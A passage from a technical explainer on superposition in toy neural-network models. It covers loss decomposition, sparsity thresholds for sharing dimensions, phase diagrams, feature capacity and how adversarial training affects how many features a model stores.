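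Assigning all of this error to interference does not settle how to split the loss when the feature's own reconstruction is also imperfect. For example, if the squared length of the first direction is 0.8 and the overlap is still −0.5, the mean squared error of the first feature's output is 0.117 when both features are active. The error would be 0.013 without the leak, and 0.0625 with the leak but a squared length of 1. These two errors add up to only 0.076, and the remaining 0.041 comes from the two causes acting together.

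Subtracting the feature's own error first therefore gives 0.013 for feature benefit and 0.104 for interference, while subtracting the leak first gives 0.055 and 0.0625. Both splits add up to the correct total, and nothing in the loss favours either. In the linear model, the mixed products average to zero, so there is no remainder to assign. With a ReLU and two or more active features, "feature benefit" and "interference" still describe real causes of error, but they are no longer separate amounts that add up to the loss.

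### When one active feature is enough

Whether L_1 dominates depends on np, the average number of active features, rather than on p alone, because there are about n/2 times as many pairs of features as single features, and each pair has an extra factor of p. The table shows the effect at p = 0.01.

| | n = 20 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of active features | 0.2 | 1 |
| Inputs with two or more active | 2% | 26% |
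| Share of nonzero inputs with two or more active | 9% | 42% |
| Chance that an active feature is not alone | 17% | 63% |

The last two rows matter most, because all-zero inputs add nothing to the loss unless a bias is positive. Even with 20 features at 99% sparsity, when one feature is active, at least one other is also active about one time in six.

Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner prove a similar condition for a variant of the model that replaces the ReLU with an odd power, such as the cube, and uses inputs symmetric around zero. Cubing shrinks a leak of 0.3 to 0.027. With the cube and enough features, a network with m dimensions can reduce the loss by order pm³, whereas storing features at right angles reduces it by only order pm. Their upper and lower bounds both give order pm³ for p up to about 1/m³, but differ for denser inputs. In the sparser range, the construction behind the lower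 bound stores about m³ features, so roughly one stored feature is active at a time when p reaches 1/m³.

The condition on np can be too strict, however, because features at right angles don't interfere with each other. For example, 100 features can fit into 50 dimensions as antipodal pairs. With p = 0.01, more than a quarter of inputs have two or more active features, but only one other feature can interfere with each. L_1 is zero for this arrangement, and the true loss is 50 × p²/3, or 0.0017, which is about 1% of the loss from dropping 50 of the features. Elhage and colleagues likewise note that features in trained models often form small groups at right angles to each other, which makes compounding interference less likely. For a given arrangement, p times the number of features that overlap with a typical feature is a better guide than np.

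L_1 can also fail to identify the best arrangement at very small p, when several arrangements tie at zero. This happens with three equally important features in a plane. With unit-length feature vectors and zero bias, each of the three pairs in the 120° arrangement contributes 0.125 to L_2, for a total of 0.375. An antipodal pair with the third feature at right angles to it has an L_2 of 0.333, because only one pair interferes. By this calculation, the antipodal arrangement is slightly better for rare features, although Elhage and colleagues suggest that the triangle is optimal for three equal features.

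Neubauer and Assis measured how far the one-active prediction holds as inputs become denser. In their six-feature model, at least one entry is always 1, and each of the others is 1 with probability 1 − S. They trained models at a range of sparsities with 200 random seeds each, once from the best hexagon and once from a noisy square. From S = 1 down to 0.964, the hexagon had the lowest loss, as L_1 predicts. At S = 0.964, about 17% of inputs have more than one active feature. At 0.938, where the share is 27%, a pentagon with one axis of symmetry had the lowest loss. At 0.892, pentagons and squares were about equally good, and at 0.811 various four-cornered arrangements were best. Models that started from the noisy square rarely found the hexagon even where it was optimal, often because one or more features got stuck with a large negative bias and an output of zero.

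## When is an extra feature worth the interference it causes?

The smallest model with more features than dimensions has two features and one dimension. The first feature has importance 1, the second has importance r, and each is active with probability p. The model can drop the second feature (W = [1, 0]), drop the first (W = [0, 1]), or store both as an antipodal pair (W = [1, −1]).

### Two features in one dimension

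If the model drops the second feature and its bias predicts the mean, p/2, the loss is the feature's variance times its importance:

r(p/3 − p²/4)

The antipodal pair, with zero biases, reconstructs every input exactly unless both features are active. When both are, each output is too low, with a mean squared error of 1/6, as calculated earlier. This happens on a fraction p² of inputs, so the loss is

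p²(1 + r)/6

Sharing the dimension is better when the second loss is below the first. Dividing both by p and multiplying by 12 gives

2p(1 + r) < 4r − 3rp, or p < 4r/(2 + 5r)

For two equally important features, the crossing is at p = 4/7 (about 0.57). For r = 0.1, it is at p = 0.16. If r is above 1, the model would drop the first feature instead, at a loss of p/3 − p²/4, and the crossing moves to p = 4/(5 + 2r). These crossings are for fixed arrangements. A trained model can also adjust the lengths and biases, which shifts the crossings.

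| p | Drop second, r = 1 | Antipodal pair, r = 1 | Drop second, r = 0.1 | Antipodal pair, r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.333 | 0.0083 | 0.183 |
| 0.5 | 0.104 | 0.083 | 0.0104 | 0.046 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.0033 | 0.0031 | 0.0018 |
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.00003 | 0.00033 | 0.00002 |

A less important feature has to be rarer to be worth storing in the same dimension as another, because sharing also adds error to the more important feature. When the second feature has a tenth of the first's importance (r = 0.1), ten elevenths of the antipodal pair's loss is error in the first feature, which the model would reconstruct perfectly if it dropped the second. For small r, the threshold on how often each feature can be active is close to 2r, so a feature with a hundredth of its partner's importance is worth storing only if each is active on fewer than about 2% of inputs.

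### Why rarity favours sharing

A dropped feature causes an error each time it is active, so its loss is roughly proportional to p. The antipodal pair causes an error only when both features are active, so its loss is proportional to p². Making both features ten times rarer divides the first loss by about ten and the second by a hundred, so however small r is, the pair has a lower loss once p is small enough.

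This depends on the ReLU removing the leak when only one feature is active. Suppose instead that both features point the same way, W = [1, 1], with zero biases. Each output is then x_1 + x_2, which is wrong by the value of the other feature, and the loss is exactly p(1 + r)/3. Dropping the second feature gives a loss of at most pr/3. Both expressions are proportional to p, so sharing a direction is worse than dropping a feature at every sparsity.

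A smaller positive overlap can still be worth accepting. In the pentagon, storing a fifth feature adds about a quarter as much loss as dropping it would, but that fraction does not approach zero as the features get rarer. Sparsity makes the loss from interference small relative to the loss from dropping a feature only where one active feature causes no error by itself.

Shi and colleagues show the same thing by changing the decoder. They store two features, each either 0 or 1, as an antipodal pair. The best linear decoder leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained, whatever the value of p. This adds up to the full variance of one feature, so the linear decoder does no better than dropping one feature and predicting its mean. With a ReLU, the unexplained share of each feature's variance is p/(1 − p), which approaches zero as p does.

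Small training runs in *Even Smaller Models of Superposition*, an online notebook, are consistent with this. The notebook trains two-feature models with equal importances. At 80% sparsity, the ReLU model gives its two weights opposite signs, but on dense data it doesn't reach this antipodal arrangement. Without a ReLU, different runs at 80% sparsity end with quite different weights. The notebook attributes this partly to local minima, but a simpler explanation is that a linear model with equal features has many equally good solutions.

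Guo and colleagues find nearly the same two powers of p in a much larger model, with 10,000 features. The loss from a dropped feature grows in proportion to p, and the loss from a stored feature grows as p², up to a logarithmic factor.

### The phase diagrams

Elhage and colleagues trained the two-feature model on a grid of settings with r between 0.1 and 10 and p between 0.01 and 1. They trained ten models at each point, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. They coloured each point by the length of the second feature's direction and by whether that direction overlapped with the first feature's.

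The resulting map has three regions. The second feature is missing in one, has the dimension to itself in another, and shares it in the third. The theoretical map that Elhage and colleagues calculated from the losses of the three fixed arrangements has the same regions. By the formulas above, the three regions meet at r = 1 and p = 4/7, and sharing begins at p = 0.16 at both the left and right edges of the map.

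The borders are sharp because each arrangement has its own loss curve, and the best arrangement changes where two curves cross. The second weight is 0 on one side of the crossing and −1 on the other. The lowest achievable loss is continuous there, but its slope changes abruptly, which physicists call a first-order phase change. For equal features, the slope as a function of p is 8/21 just below p = 4/7 and 1/21 just above.

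With three features in two dimensions, the third feature has a further option. If its importance is r and the other two have importance 1, the fixed arrangements have these losses:

| Arrangement | Loss |
|---|---|
| Drop the third feature | r(p/3 − p²/4) |
| Drop one of the others | p/3 − p²/4 |
| Pair the third with one of the others | p²(1 + r)/6 |
| Pair the other two, third has its own dimension | p²/3 |

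For r below 1, the border is still p = 4r/(2 + 5r). For r above 1, the border in one dimension fell as r rose, because an important feature could share only by taking on interference itself. With two dimensions, the model can give the important feature its own dimension and pair the other two in the second. Those two are equally important, so they should share whenever p is below 4/7, no matter how large r is.

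Elhage and colleagues compared these four arrangements and left out the triangle, in which all three features overlap. The earlier calculation for rare, equally important features gives the triangle a slightly higher loss than a pair plus a separate feature, so leaving it out probably matters little in that case.

They also traced a crossing directly, with five equally important features in two dimensions. When all five had an activation probability of 0.05, the best arrangement was a regular pentagon. As they made one feature rarer, the other four directions moved towards it, and the pentagon deformed smoothly until that feature was about 2.5 times rarer than the rest. Beyond this point, two antipodal pairs had the lower loss, and the rare feature was no longer represented.

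Training often stopped in the worse of the two arrangements, so Elhage and colleagues had to fit each model several times and keep the best result. But the worse solutions also let them plot both loss curves on either side of the point where they cross.

The threshold of 4/7 should carry over to larger models with equally important features, because antipodal pairs at right angles don't interfere with one another. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) trained models with 100 such features and 20 dimensions. Superposition began when 1/p was about 1.7 (p near 0.59), compared with the 1.75 predicted from the fixed arrangements. At about 1/p = 4, the models began to store more than two features per dimension.

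### How the threshold depends on the comparison

The value 4/7 depends on which biases and lengths we allow, the distribution of the feature values, and how well the model predicts a feature it has dropped. It is therefore not a constant of the model, even though it agrees closely with one experiment.

Gerraty (2023), in *Exact Phase Transitions in TMS*, removed the biases and calculated the loss of the two-feature model for every W, with equal importances. If each feature is active with probability p, the best antipodal pair has a squared length of (8 − 5p)/(8 − 6p). This is slightly more than 1 because longer directions partly make up for the features cancelling when both are active. The antipodal pair has a lower loss than W = [1/√2, 1/√2], which outputs the average of the two features for each, until p reaches about 0.58.

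Tom McGrath of DeepMind described this averaging solution in a comment published with Elhage and colleagues' paper, and called it a "confused feature" regime. Both outputs are wrong by half of x_1 − x_2, so the loss is the mean of (x_1 − x_2)²/2, which is p/3 − p²/4. This equals the loss from dropping a feature in a model with biases, the alternative used in our calculation. Without biases, a model that drops a feature has to predict it as zero, at a loss of p/3, so averaging is better. Removing the biases therefore barely moves the threshold, because the model can still get the same loss by averaging.

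McGrath also found that in some parts of the diagram the best weights change smoothly with sparsity instead of jumping. He says this explains the blurry area where the three regions meet. But the switch between the antipodal and averaging solutions appears to be abrupt. For some settings, both are minima of the loss, and near a transition the better one can be much harder to reach by training.

Allowing biases can lower the antipodal pair's loss further. At p = 0.6, just above the threshold, the loss is 0.110 when a feature is dropped and 0.120 for the antipodal pair with zero biases. Raising both biases to 0.1 lowers the pair's loss to 0.105. The positive bias adds a small error when a feature is inactive, but it compensates for outputs that are too low when both features are active.

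For two equal features, some overlapping arrangement has a lower loss than dropping one at every p below 1. One example is W = [1/√2, −1/√2] with both biases at p/2, which has the same loss as dropping a feature in the linear model. Adding the ReLU lowers the loss because it changes only negative outputs and moves them closer to the true values. The gain is tiny on nearly dense data, and the model stores only the difference between the two features, from which it recovers about half of each.

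Whether two features should share a dimension also depends on the values they take. For the on/off features of Shi and colleagues, an antipodal pair with zero biases has a loss of 2p². When both features are on, they cancel exactly and both outputs are zero, so each feature loses as much as if the model had dropped it. With values drawn uniformly from [0,1], each feature loses on average only half as much as a dropped feature when both are on, so those features can share a dimension at higher p.

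| Feature values | Dropped feature predicted as | Loss from dropping | Loss from sharing | Sharing is better for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on [0,1] | zero | p/3 | p²/3 | p < 1 |
| Uniform on [0,1] | its mean | p/3 − p²/4 | p²/3 | p < 4/7 |
| On/off | zero | p | 2p² | p < 1/2 |
| On/off | its mean | p − p² | 2p² | p < 1/3 |

Shi and colleagues give the threshold of 1/2 and point out that predicting the mean would improve on their baseline. Using the mean lowers the threshold to 1/3. Anyone comparing thresholds from different papers should first check which baseline each paper uses, since a weak prediction for the dropped feature makes superposition look useful at densities where it isn't.

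To avoid depending on particular biases, Shi and colleagues define the superposition benefit of an arrangement W:

S(W) = (lowest R* of any arrangement without overlap) − R*(W)

Here S is a function of W, not the sparsity. R*(W) is the expected squared error with the best decoder from a chosen class, such as linear maps followed by a ReLU. The arrangements without overlap also have m dimensions, so they can store at most m features. A positive S(W) means that overlap does better than the best arrangement without it.

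Suppose two on/off features are each on with probability p = 0.4. Dropping one and predicting its mean gives a loss of 0.24, while storing both as an antipodal pair with zero biases gives a loss of 0.32. The best ReLU decoder for the antipodal pair multiplies the hidden value by about 0.69 and adds 0.31, which reduces the pair's loss to 0.222. The superposition benefit is therefore about 0.018, even though p is above the zero-bias threshold of 1/3. With decoders of this form, the benefit remains positive up to p = 1/2.

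The definition has to specify the class of decoders allowed. With no limits on the decoder, W = [1, 0.5] would allow perfect recovery of two on/off features, because the four possible inputs give four different hidden values. Shi and colleagues note that the phase diagrams show where training ended up, not S(W). The result of training need not be the best arrangement of either kind. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research found that the diagrams look quite different with other activation functions.

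### Raising the price of interference

If the balance between benefit and interference determines what a model stores, then the model should store fewer features when interference adds more to the loss. Adversarial training is one way to test this. It trains the model on both ordinary inputs and adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed slightly to cause a large error.

Two overlapping features normally cause little interference on average because they are rarely active together. An attacker can exploit superposition by activating them together on any input, so the factor of p² no longer keeps the interference small.

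A change of length δ to the input can shift one output, before the ReLU, by up to δ times the length of that feature's row in W^T W. If the stored directions have length one and cover the space evenly, the squared length of that row equals the number of stored features per dimension, which is 1 for features at right angles, 2 for antipodal pairs and 2.5 for the pentagon.

Elhage and colleagues attacked trained toy models by changing their inputs by one tenth of the average input's length. The models became more than three times as vulnerable as superposition formed, and their vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension. Adversarial training then reduced superposition, as expected from the argument, but removing it entirely required attacks 80% as long as the input, which they called unreasonably large. Each attack targeted a single random feature, so stronger attacks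 of the same length might have reduced superposition further.

Gorton and Lewis repeated the test with attacks that follow the gradient of the whole loss, and gave attacked and ordinary inputs equal weight in training. At a given sparsity, the adversarially trained models stored fewer features per dimension, and the average overlap between features was about half as large. The geometry of the remaining overlaps was very similar. The number of features per dimension doesn't by itself account for a dip in vulnerability when models switched to antipodal pairs. Gorton and Lewis don't explain the dip, but they suspect that some patterns of overlap are easier to attack than others.

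Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, found that adversarially trained models have fewer features per dimension because they drop some features, rather than shortening all their directions. With 100 features and 20 dimensions, they dropped more features than ordinary models at all four sparsities tested between 0.78 and 0.90. The features they kept were close to antipodal. Elimadi chose this range because the effect was consistent there, so the result doesn't show how common the effect is. At sparsities of 0.98 and above, both kinds of model stored all the features.

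In a second experiment, Elimadi multiplied 30 of the features by 6 and the other 70 by 0.2. The adversarially trained models dropped exactly the 70 small features at every sparsity. Ordinary models dropped none at sparsities of 0.88 and 0.90. However, Elimadi counts a feature as stored if its direction is longer than 0.01, and a direction about that long returns only a ten-thousandth of the feature's value.

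Elimadi explains the result by saying that adversarial training abandons features that don't survive small changes to the input, with harmful interference as one of the reasons. The second experiment can't separate interference from a more direct cause, which is that the attacker can overwrite a small feature completely. The attack is a tenth as long as the average input, whose length comes almost entirely from the large features. At a sparsity of 0.90, the attack's length is roughly 0.9, while a small feature never exceeds 0.2. Storing a small feature would therefore be of little use even in a dimension of its own. The first experiment, where all features have the same size, is better evidence that interference matters.

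Results on whether adversarial training reduces superposition in real networks are mixed. Gorton and Lewis found that sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activity of ResNet18, an image classifier, more accurately when it had been adversarially trained, which they take as a sign of less superposition. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, instead estimated the number of features from how evenly activity is spread across a sparse autoencoder's units. In their experiments on small image datasets, adversarial training reduced this number when the task was hard or the network was small, but increased it when the task was easy and the network had spare capacity.

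An increase in the number of stored features would contradict the argument if adversarial training changed only the harm from interference. In the toy model it changes little else, because the features and their importances are fixed in advance. But a classifier learns its own features, and some that add little on ordinary images may become valuable on attacked images. Adversarial training can then raise both the benefit of storing more features and the harm from interference, so the number stored can rise or fall.

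## How are a few dimensions divided among many features of unequal importance?

We can list the sensible arrangements of two or three features and compare their losses, but the list becomes far too long with many features of different importance. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) instead treats the hidden dimensions as a budget. (Polysemanticity is the tendency of single neurons to respond to several unrelated features.) Each feature takes up some fraction of a dimension, and in the best division, moving capacity from one feature to another cannot lower the loss. The paper then works out this budget exactly for a small model.

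### Capacity

The fraction of a dimension that feature i has to itself is its capacity:

C_i = ||W_i||⁴ / Σ_j (W_i·W_j)²

The sum includes j = i, so C_i is at most 1. A dropped feature has capacity 0 by convention, and a feature at right angles to all others has capacity 1. When the feature vectors have equal lengths, each member of an antipodal pair has capacity 1/2, each of three features at 120° has 2/3, and each corner of a regular pentagon has 2/5.

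If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, feature i's capacity C_i equals the share of the variance in its output, before the bias and the ReLU, that comes from feature i itself. In an antipodal pair, half of that variance comes from the other feature.

Elhage and colleagues define the same quantity under the name feature dimensionality:

D_i = ||W_i||² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i·W_j)²

Shi and colleagues point out that multiplying the numerator and denominator of D_i by ||W_i||² gives C_i. They also warn that capacity describes only the geometry of the directions, not how accurately a decoder recovers the feature. For example, shrinking the vectors of a pentagon from squared length 1 to 0.4 leaves every capacity at 2/5 but reduces the signal in each output by more than half.

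### Why the capacities add up to at most m

However many features there are, their capacities add up to no more than the number of dimensions. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, give a short proof. Let F = WW^T, an m-by-m matrix, and suppose that the feature directions span all m dimensions, so that F has an inverse. The denominator of C_i is then W_i^T F W_i. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

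||W_i||⁴ ≤ (W_i^T F W_i)(W_i^T F⁻¹ W_i)

and therefore C_i ≤ W_i^T F⁻¹ W_i. Since F is the sum of all the matrices W_i W_i^T, the right-hand sides add up to the trace of F⁻¹F, which is m.

The pentagon reaches this limit, since 5 × 2/5 = 2. Two perpendicular unit vectors and a third halfway between them fall short of it. The perpendicular vectors have a capacity of 2/3 each and the third has 1/2, for a total of 1.83 in two dimensions.

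The total equals m only if F maps every stored direction to a multiple of itself. Scherlis and colleagues prove that in that case the stored features fall into blocks at right angles to each other. Within a block, the directions cover the available dimensions evenly, and each feature's capacity is proportional to its squared length. They also prove that for any list of capacities between 0 and 1 that adds up to m, some set of directions has exactly those capacities.

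### A network with quadratic units

The model of Scherlis and colleagues computes a single number from the features instead of reconstructing them. Its target is

y = Σ_i v_i x_i²

where v_i is a positive number that serves as the importance of feature i. The network has m neurons, fewer than the number of features. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the features and squares it, and the network adds up the results and a bias:

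ŷ = ||Wx||² + b

Unlike the autoencoder, this model applies the nonlinearity to the hidden layer and has no decoder. Importance sets how much a feature contributes to the target, whereas in the autoencoder it sets how heavily the loss weights the feature's error. The features are still independent, but each has mean 0 and variance 1, so they can be negative.

Expanding the square gives the error:

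ŷ − y = b + Σ_i (||W_i||² − v_i) x_i² + Σ_{i≠j} (W_i·W_j) x_i x_j

The target contains no products of different features, so any product x_i x_j in the output is interference. The coefficient of x_i² is correct when ||W_i||² = v_i.

With the best bias, the average squared error is again just the variance of the error. The variance of x_i² is k − 1, where k is the average of x_i⁴. (Here k no longer counts active features.) The variance of x_i x_j is 1, and each pair appears twice in the sum, so it contributes (2 W_i·W_j)². All covariances between these terms are zero, because each contains at least one feature whose average is zero. The loss is therefore exactly

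L = (k − 1) Σ_i (||W_i||² − v_i)² + 2 Σ_{i≠j} (W_i·W_j)²

This is again a feature-benefit term plus an interference term, but now the distribution of the features changes their relative weight.

### Kurtosis as a measure of sparsity

Here k is a feature's kurtosis, its fourth moment after rescaling to mean 0 and variance 1. It is large when the feature is usually near zero and occasionally far from it. Kurtosis is 3 for a normal distribution and 1.8 for a uniform one.

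Sparsity raises the kurtosis. If a feature is active with probability p and its active values are symmetric around zero, its kurtosis is that of the active values divided by p. For uniform active values,

k = 9/(5p)

This gives 1.8 for dense features, 3 at p = 0.6, 18 at p = 0.1 and 180 at p = 0.01.

Higher kurtosis favours sharing dimensions because interference requires two active features; if only one is active, every product x_i x_j is zero. Without rescaling to variance 1, making features rarer would shrink the feature-benefit term roughly in proportion to p and the interference term in proportion to p². The ReLU autoencoder has the same two powers of p, but here no ReLU is needed to remove the leak from a single active feature.

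### The loss in terms of capacity

Write q_i for the squared length ||W_i||². By the definition of capacity, the squared overlaps of feature i with all other features add up to q_i²/C_i − q_i². Substituting this into the loss gives

L = Σ_i [ (k − 1)(q_i − v_i)² + 2q_i² (1/C_i − 1) ]

The loss is now a sum with one part per feature, and each part depends only on that feature's length and capacity. This is possible because the interference term weights all overlaps equally, so only each feature's total overlap matters, which capacity measures.

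The marginal gain of feature i is the rate at which the loss falls as its capacity grows:

−∂L/∂C_i = 2q_i²/C_i²

The gain doesn't depend on which or how many features overlap with feature i. It is never negative, so the best solution uses all m dimensions.

The best length for a given capacity follows from setting the derivative with respect to q_i to zero:

q_i = (k − 1)v_i / (k − 3 + 2/C_i)

A feature with a full dimension has q_i = v_i, the correct coefficient. If a feature has less capacity, the best length for its direction is shorter, because this reduces the interference.

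At the best length, the loss from feature i is (k − 1)v_i² if it has no capacity and zero if it has a full dimension. In between, the fraction of the loss that remains is 2(1 − C_i)/((k − 3)C_i + 2):

| Kurtosis | p, for uniform active values | Loss left at C = 1/4 | Loss left at C = 1/2 | Loss left at C = 3/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 1 | 88% | 71% | 45% |
| 3 | 0.6 | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| 11 | 0.16 | 38% | 17% | 6% |
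| 180 | 0.01 | 3% | 1% | 0.4% |

When the features' kurtosis is above 3, giving a feature more of a dimension has diminishing returns. At k = 11, the first half of a dimension removes 83% of the loss from dropping a feature, and the second half removes the other 17%, so splitting a dimension between two equally important features is much better than giving it all to one. Returns increase when the kurtosis is below 3. At k = 1.8, the first half removes only 29% of the loss, so it is better to store one feature fully and drop the other.

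### The allocation rule

Suppose that k is above 3 and that two features each have a capacity strictly between 0 and 1. If their marginal gains differ, moving a little capacity to the feature with the larger gain lowers the loss. In the best solution, all such features therefore have the same marginal gain, and so the same ratio q_i/C_i. Call this ratio λ. Combining it with the formula for the best length gives the rule:

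- If v_i is at least λ, feature i has a full dimension.
- If v_i is at most 2λ/(k − 1), the network drops feature i.
- Otherwise, C_i = [ (k − 1)v_i/λ − 2 ] / (k − 3).

The capacities must add up to m, which determines λ. Every sharing feature then has a marginal gain of 2λ². A feature with a full dimension has a marginal gain at least this high, with equality at the threshold, but cannot use more than one dimension. A dropped feature would gain too little even from its first small share. Scherlis and colleagues also check that some set of directions has both the required capacities and lengths. Such a set exists because the rule makes squared length proportional to capacity among the sharing features, as in a block that uses its dimensions fully.

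If k is 3 or less, sharing never lowers the loss, and the best solution gives a full dimension to each of the m features with the largest v_i. At k = 3, both terms have weight 2, so the loss is twice the squared distance between W^T W and the diagonal matrix of the v_i. If every v_i is 1, this loss has the same form as that of the linear autoencoder with equal importances. In both cases, returns are flat, so equally important features can divide a dimension in any way without changing the loss.

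### Four features in two dimensions

For example, with k = 11, two dimensions and four features of importance 3, 1, 1 and 0.1, we can guess that the first feature gets a full dimension, the fourth gets nothing and the middle two share the other dimension. The middle two are equally important, so each has a capacity of 1/2. Then (10/λ − 2)/8 = 1/2, which gives λ = 5/3. The guess is correct because 3 is above the threshold for a full dimension, λ = 5/3, 0.1 is below the threshold for any capacity, 2λ/(k − 1) = 1/3, and 1 lies between the two.

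| Importance v_i | Marginal gain at C = 0 | Marginal gain at C = 1 | Capacity | Squared length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 450 | 18 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 50 | 2 | 1/2 | 5/6 |
| 1 | 50 | 2 | 1/2 | 5/6 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

The two sharing features each have a marginal gain of 2λ², or 5.6. Taking capacity away from the first feature would lose 18 per unit at first, and giving some to the fourth would gain at most 0.5 per unit.

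The total loss is 3.43. Of this, 2.78 comes from interference between the middle features, 0.56 from their shortened directions and 0.1 from the dropped feature. Dropping one of the middle features and giving the other a full dimension would raise the loss to 10.1.

As the kurtosis k rises, the lower threshold falls. The fourth feature gets some capacity once k passes 39. If active values are uniformly distributed, this happens when each feature is active on fewer than about 4.6% of inputs. The first feature keeps its own dimension however sparse the data is. For very large k, the shares within the second dimension become proportional to importance, and λ approaches the total importance of the three features sharing it, 2.1, which is still below 3.

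### The phase diagram

Scherlis and colleagues also worked out the rule for six features and three neurons, where five features have importance 1 and the sixth has importance V. Their formulas imply that the network drops the sixth feature if V is at most 10/(3k + 1) and gives it a full dimension if V is at least 5(k − 1)/(2k + 4).

| p, for uniform active values | Kurtosis | Dropped below V = | Full dimension above V = |
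|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 6 | 0.53 | 1.56 |
| 0.1 | 18 | 0.18 | 2.13 |
| 0.01 | 180 | 0.018 | 2.46 |

When the data is denser than in the first row, the sixth feature's capacity jumps from 0 to 1 as V passes 1. When the data is sparser, its capacity rises continuously from 0 to 1 between the two thresholds. The lower threshold approaches zero as the features get rarer, but the upper one never exceeds 2.5. Sparsity therefore lets unimportant features have some capacity, while very important ones still get a full dimension each.

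Training the network at different values of V and sparsity confirmed this map. Scherlis and colleagues then replaced the square with a ReLU or a GeLU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, in both the target and the network. The maps kept the same general shape, with a jump on fairly dense data and a gradual rise on sparse data. This suggests that diminishing returns on sparse features don't depend on squaring, although the exact thresholds do.

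### What carries over to the ReLU autoencoder

The argument for equal marginal gains applies to any model in which extra capacity never raises the loss and every division of the budget is possible. The simple form of the quadratic model's loss, in which a feature's length and capacity determine its contribution, does not hold in general. For example, two features in one dimension have a capacity of 1/2 each whether they point in the same direction or in opposite directions, and the quadratic model has the same loss in both cases. In the ReLU autoencoder with zero biases and unit lengths, the loss is 2/p times as large when they point in the same direction, or 200 times as large at p = 0.01.

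The simple form doesn't hold when features have unequal importance, even without a ReLU. The autoencoder's interference term weights each leak by the importance of the disturbed feature, so the loss depends on which features overlap as well as on the total overlap.

The kurtosis threshold of 3 is also specific to the quadratic model. In the ReLU autoencoder with zero bias, the threshold for sharing between two equally important features is p = 4/7 for uniform values and p = 1/3 for on/off values. These correspond to kurtosis values of about 2.05 and exactly 1.5, so sharing does not start at a single kurtosis value in this model.

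ReLU autoencoders also use the full budget, at least when features are equally important. Ivanov and colleagues trained 3,200 of them with 1,024 features each, between 16 and 512 dimensions and sparsities from 0 to 0.99. The capacities added up to approximately m throughout, though the sum differed from m slightly more at high sparsity. Their main experiments gave all features the same importance and sparsity, so they don't test how a network divides the budget among unequal features.

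Guo and colleagues provide some evidence on that question from their 10,000-feature autoencoders, where they also varied how often features are active, though not how important they are. When there were too few dimensions for all the features, the frequent ones were more likely to have a direction. Among the stored features, more frequent ones had a larger share of the dimensions in their analysis. They measured this share by the leverage score, which is the upper bound W_i^T F⁻¹ W_i from the proof above, computed after rescaling the directions to length one. But the frequent features had shorter directions, while in the quadratic model features with a larger share have longer ones. Guo and colleagues explain that frequent features receive less interference and so need a less negative bias. This causes less shrinkage, so their directions need less extra length to compensate.

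Whether a very important feature shares a dimension also depends on how many dimensions there are. Scherlis and colleagues trained the autoencoder with six features and found that a feature orders of magnitude more important than the others could still share in three dimensions, but this did not happen in five. The losses of fixed arrangements explain both results. In three dimensions, giving the important feature its own dimension leaves two for the other five features. Their best arrangement on very sparse data is a pentagon, whose loss is proportional to p. Three antipodal pairs have a loss proportional to p², so they remain better until the important feature is roughly 40 times as important as the others at p = 0.01, and more than 400 times as important at p = 0.001. In five dimensions, the other five features need only one antipodal pair to fit into the remaining four dimensions, so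 giving the important feature its own dimension adds almost no loss.

The autoencoder's map also has a large region where capacity stays close to 1/2, whereas in the quadratic model it changes steadily. Scherlis and colleagues attribute this difference to how features are grouped into blocks. In the quadratic model, all features that share dimensions belong to one large block, where capacities can take any values but determine the features' relative lengths. The lengths that minimize the quadratic loss follow the same proportion. In the autoencoder, the target length of every stored feature is close to 1, whatever its importance, so one large block would give all its features nearly equal capacity. Several small blocks allow unequal capacities at equal lengths, for example a full dimension for one feature and half a dimension for each member of an antipodal pair. The capacities within each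 block must add up to a whole number of dimensions, which is why the autoencoder divides its capacity in steps.

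## Which independent features end up sharing a dimension?

Capacity measures how much of a dimension a feature has to itself, but not which features it shares with. For antipodal pairs, the loss gives a direct answer. A pair with unit lengths and zero biases causes errors only when both of its features are active. If features i and j have different activation probabilities and importances, the earlier formula for the pair's loss becomes

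p_i p_j (I_i + I_j)/6

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) uses the term "simultaneous interference" for interference between features that are active at the same time. Alternating interference occurs when an active feature adds to the output for an inactive one, and in an antipodal pair the ReLU removes it completely.

The formula is exact for these fixed vectors at any sparsity. Its predictions about which features share a dimension still need to be checked against trained models, because training also adjusts the vectors' lengths and the biases, and doesn't always find the best arrangement.

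### Equally frequent features

If every feature has the same activation probability p, the pairs add p²/6 times the total importance of their features to the loss. Regrouping the same features into different pairs doesn't change this amount. Importance therefore determines which features share a dimension, but not how they are paired.

Take six features with importances 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 in four dimensions, with p = 0.1. To store all six, the model needs two pairs of features that each share a dimension. The loss is lowest when the two most important features have a dimension each and the other four are paired. There are three ways to pair them, and each gives a loss of 0.01 × 10/6, or 0.0167.

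Adjusting the lengths breaks the tie, but only just. To the next order in p, the best lengths lower the loss of a pair by

(p³/192) × (I_i²/I_j + I_j²/I_i)

This reduction is larger for unequal partners, so pairing 4 with 1 and 3 with 2 becomes best. It beats pairing 4 with 3 and 2 with 1 by about 0.3% of the loss, which is probably too little to matter in training.

Scherlis and colleagues summarize the earlier experiments by saying that features of similar importance were more likely to be in superposition. This pattern can arise without features being matched by importance. The most important features have their own dimensions and the least important ones aren't represented, so the features that share dimensions come from a limited range of importance.

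Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained a ReLU model with 32 features, eight dimensions, importances of 0.9^i and a sparsity of 0.95. The model stored the 22 most important features and dropped the other ten. The most important feature formed an antipodal pair with the sixth, and the second with the ninth. The paired features are neither neighbours in importance nor at opposite extremes, as we would expect if the choice of partner hardly affects the loss. But this is a single model, and it stores 2.75 features per dimension, so many of its features must overlap in more complicated ways than pairs.

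### Features with different frequencies

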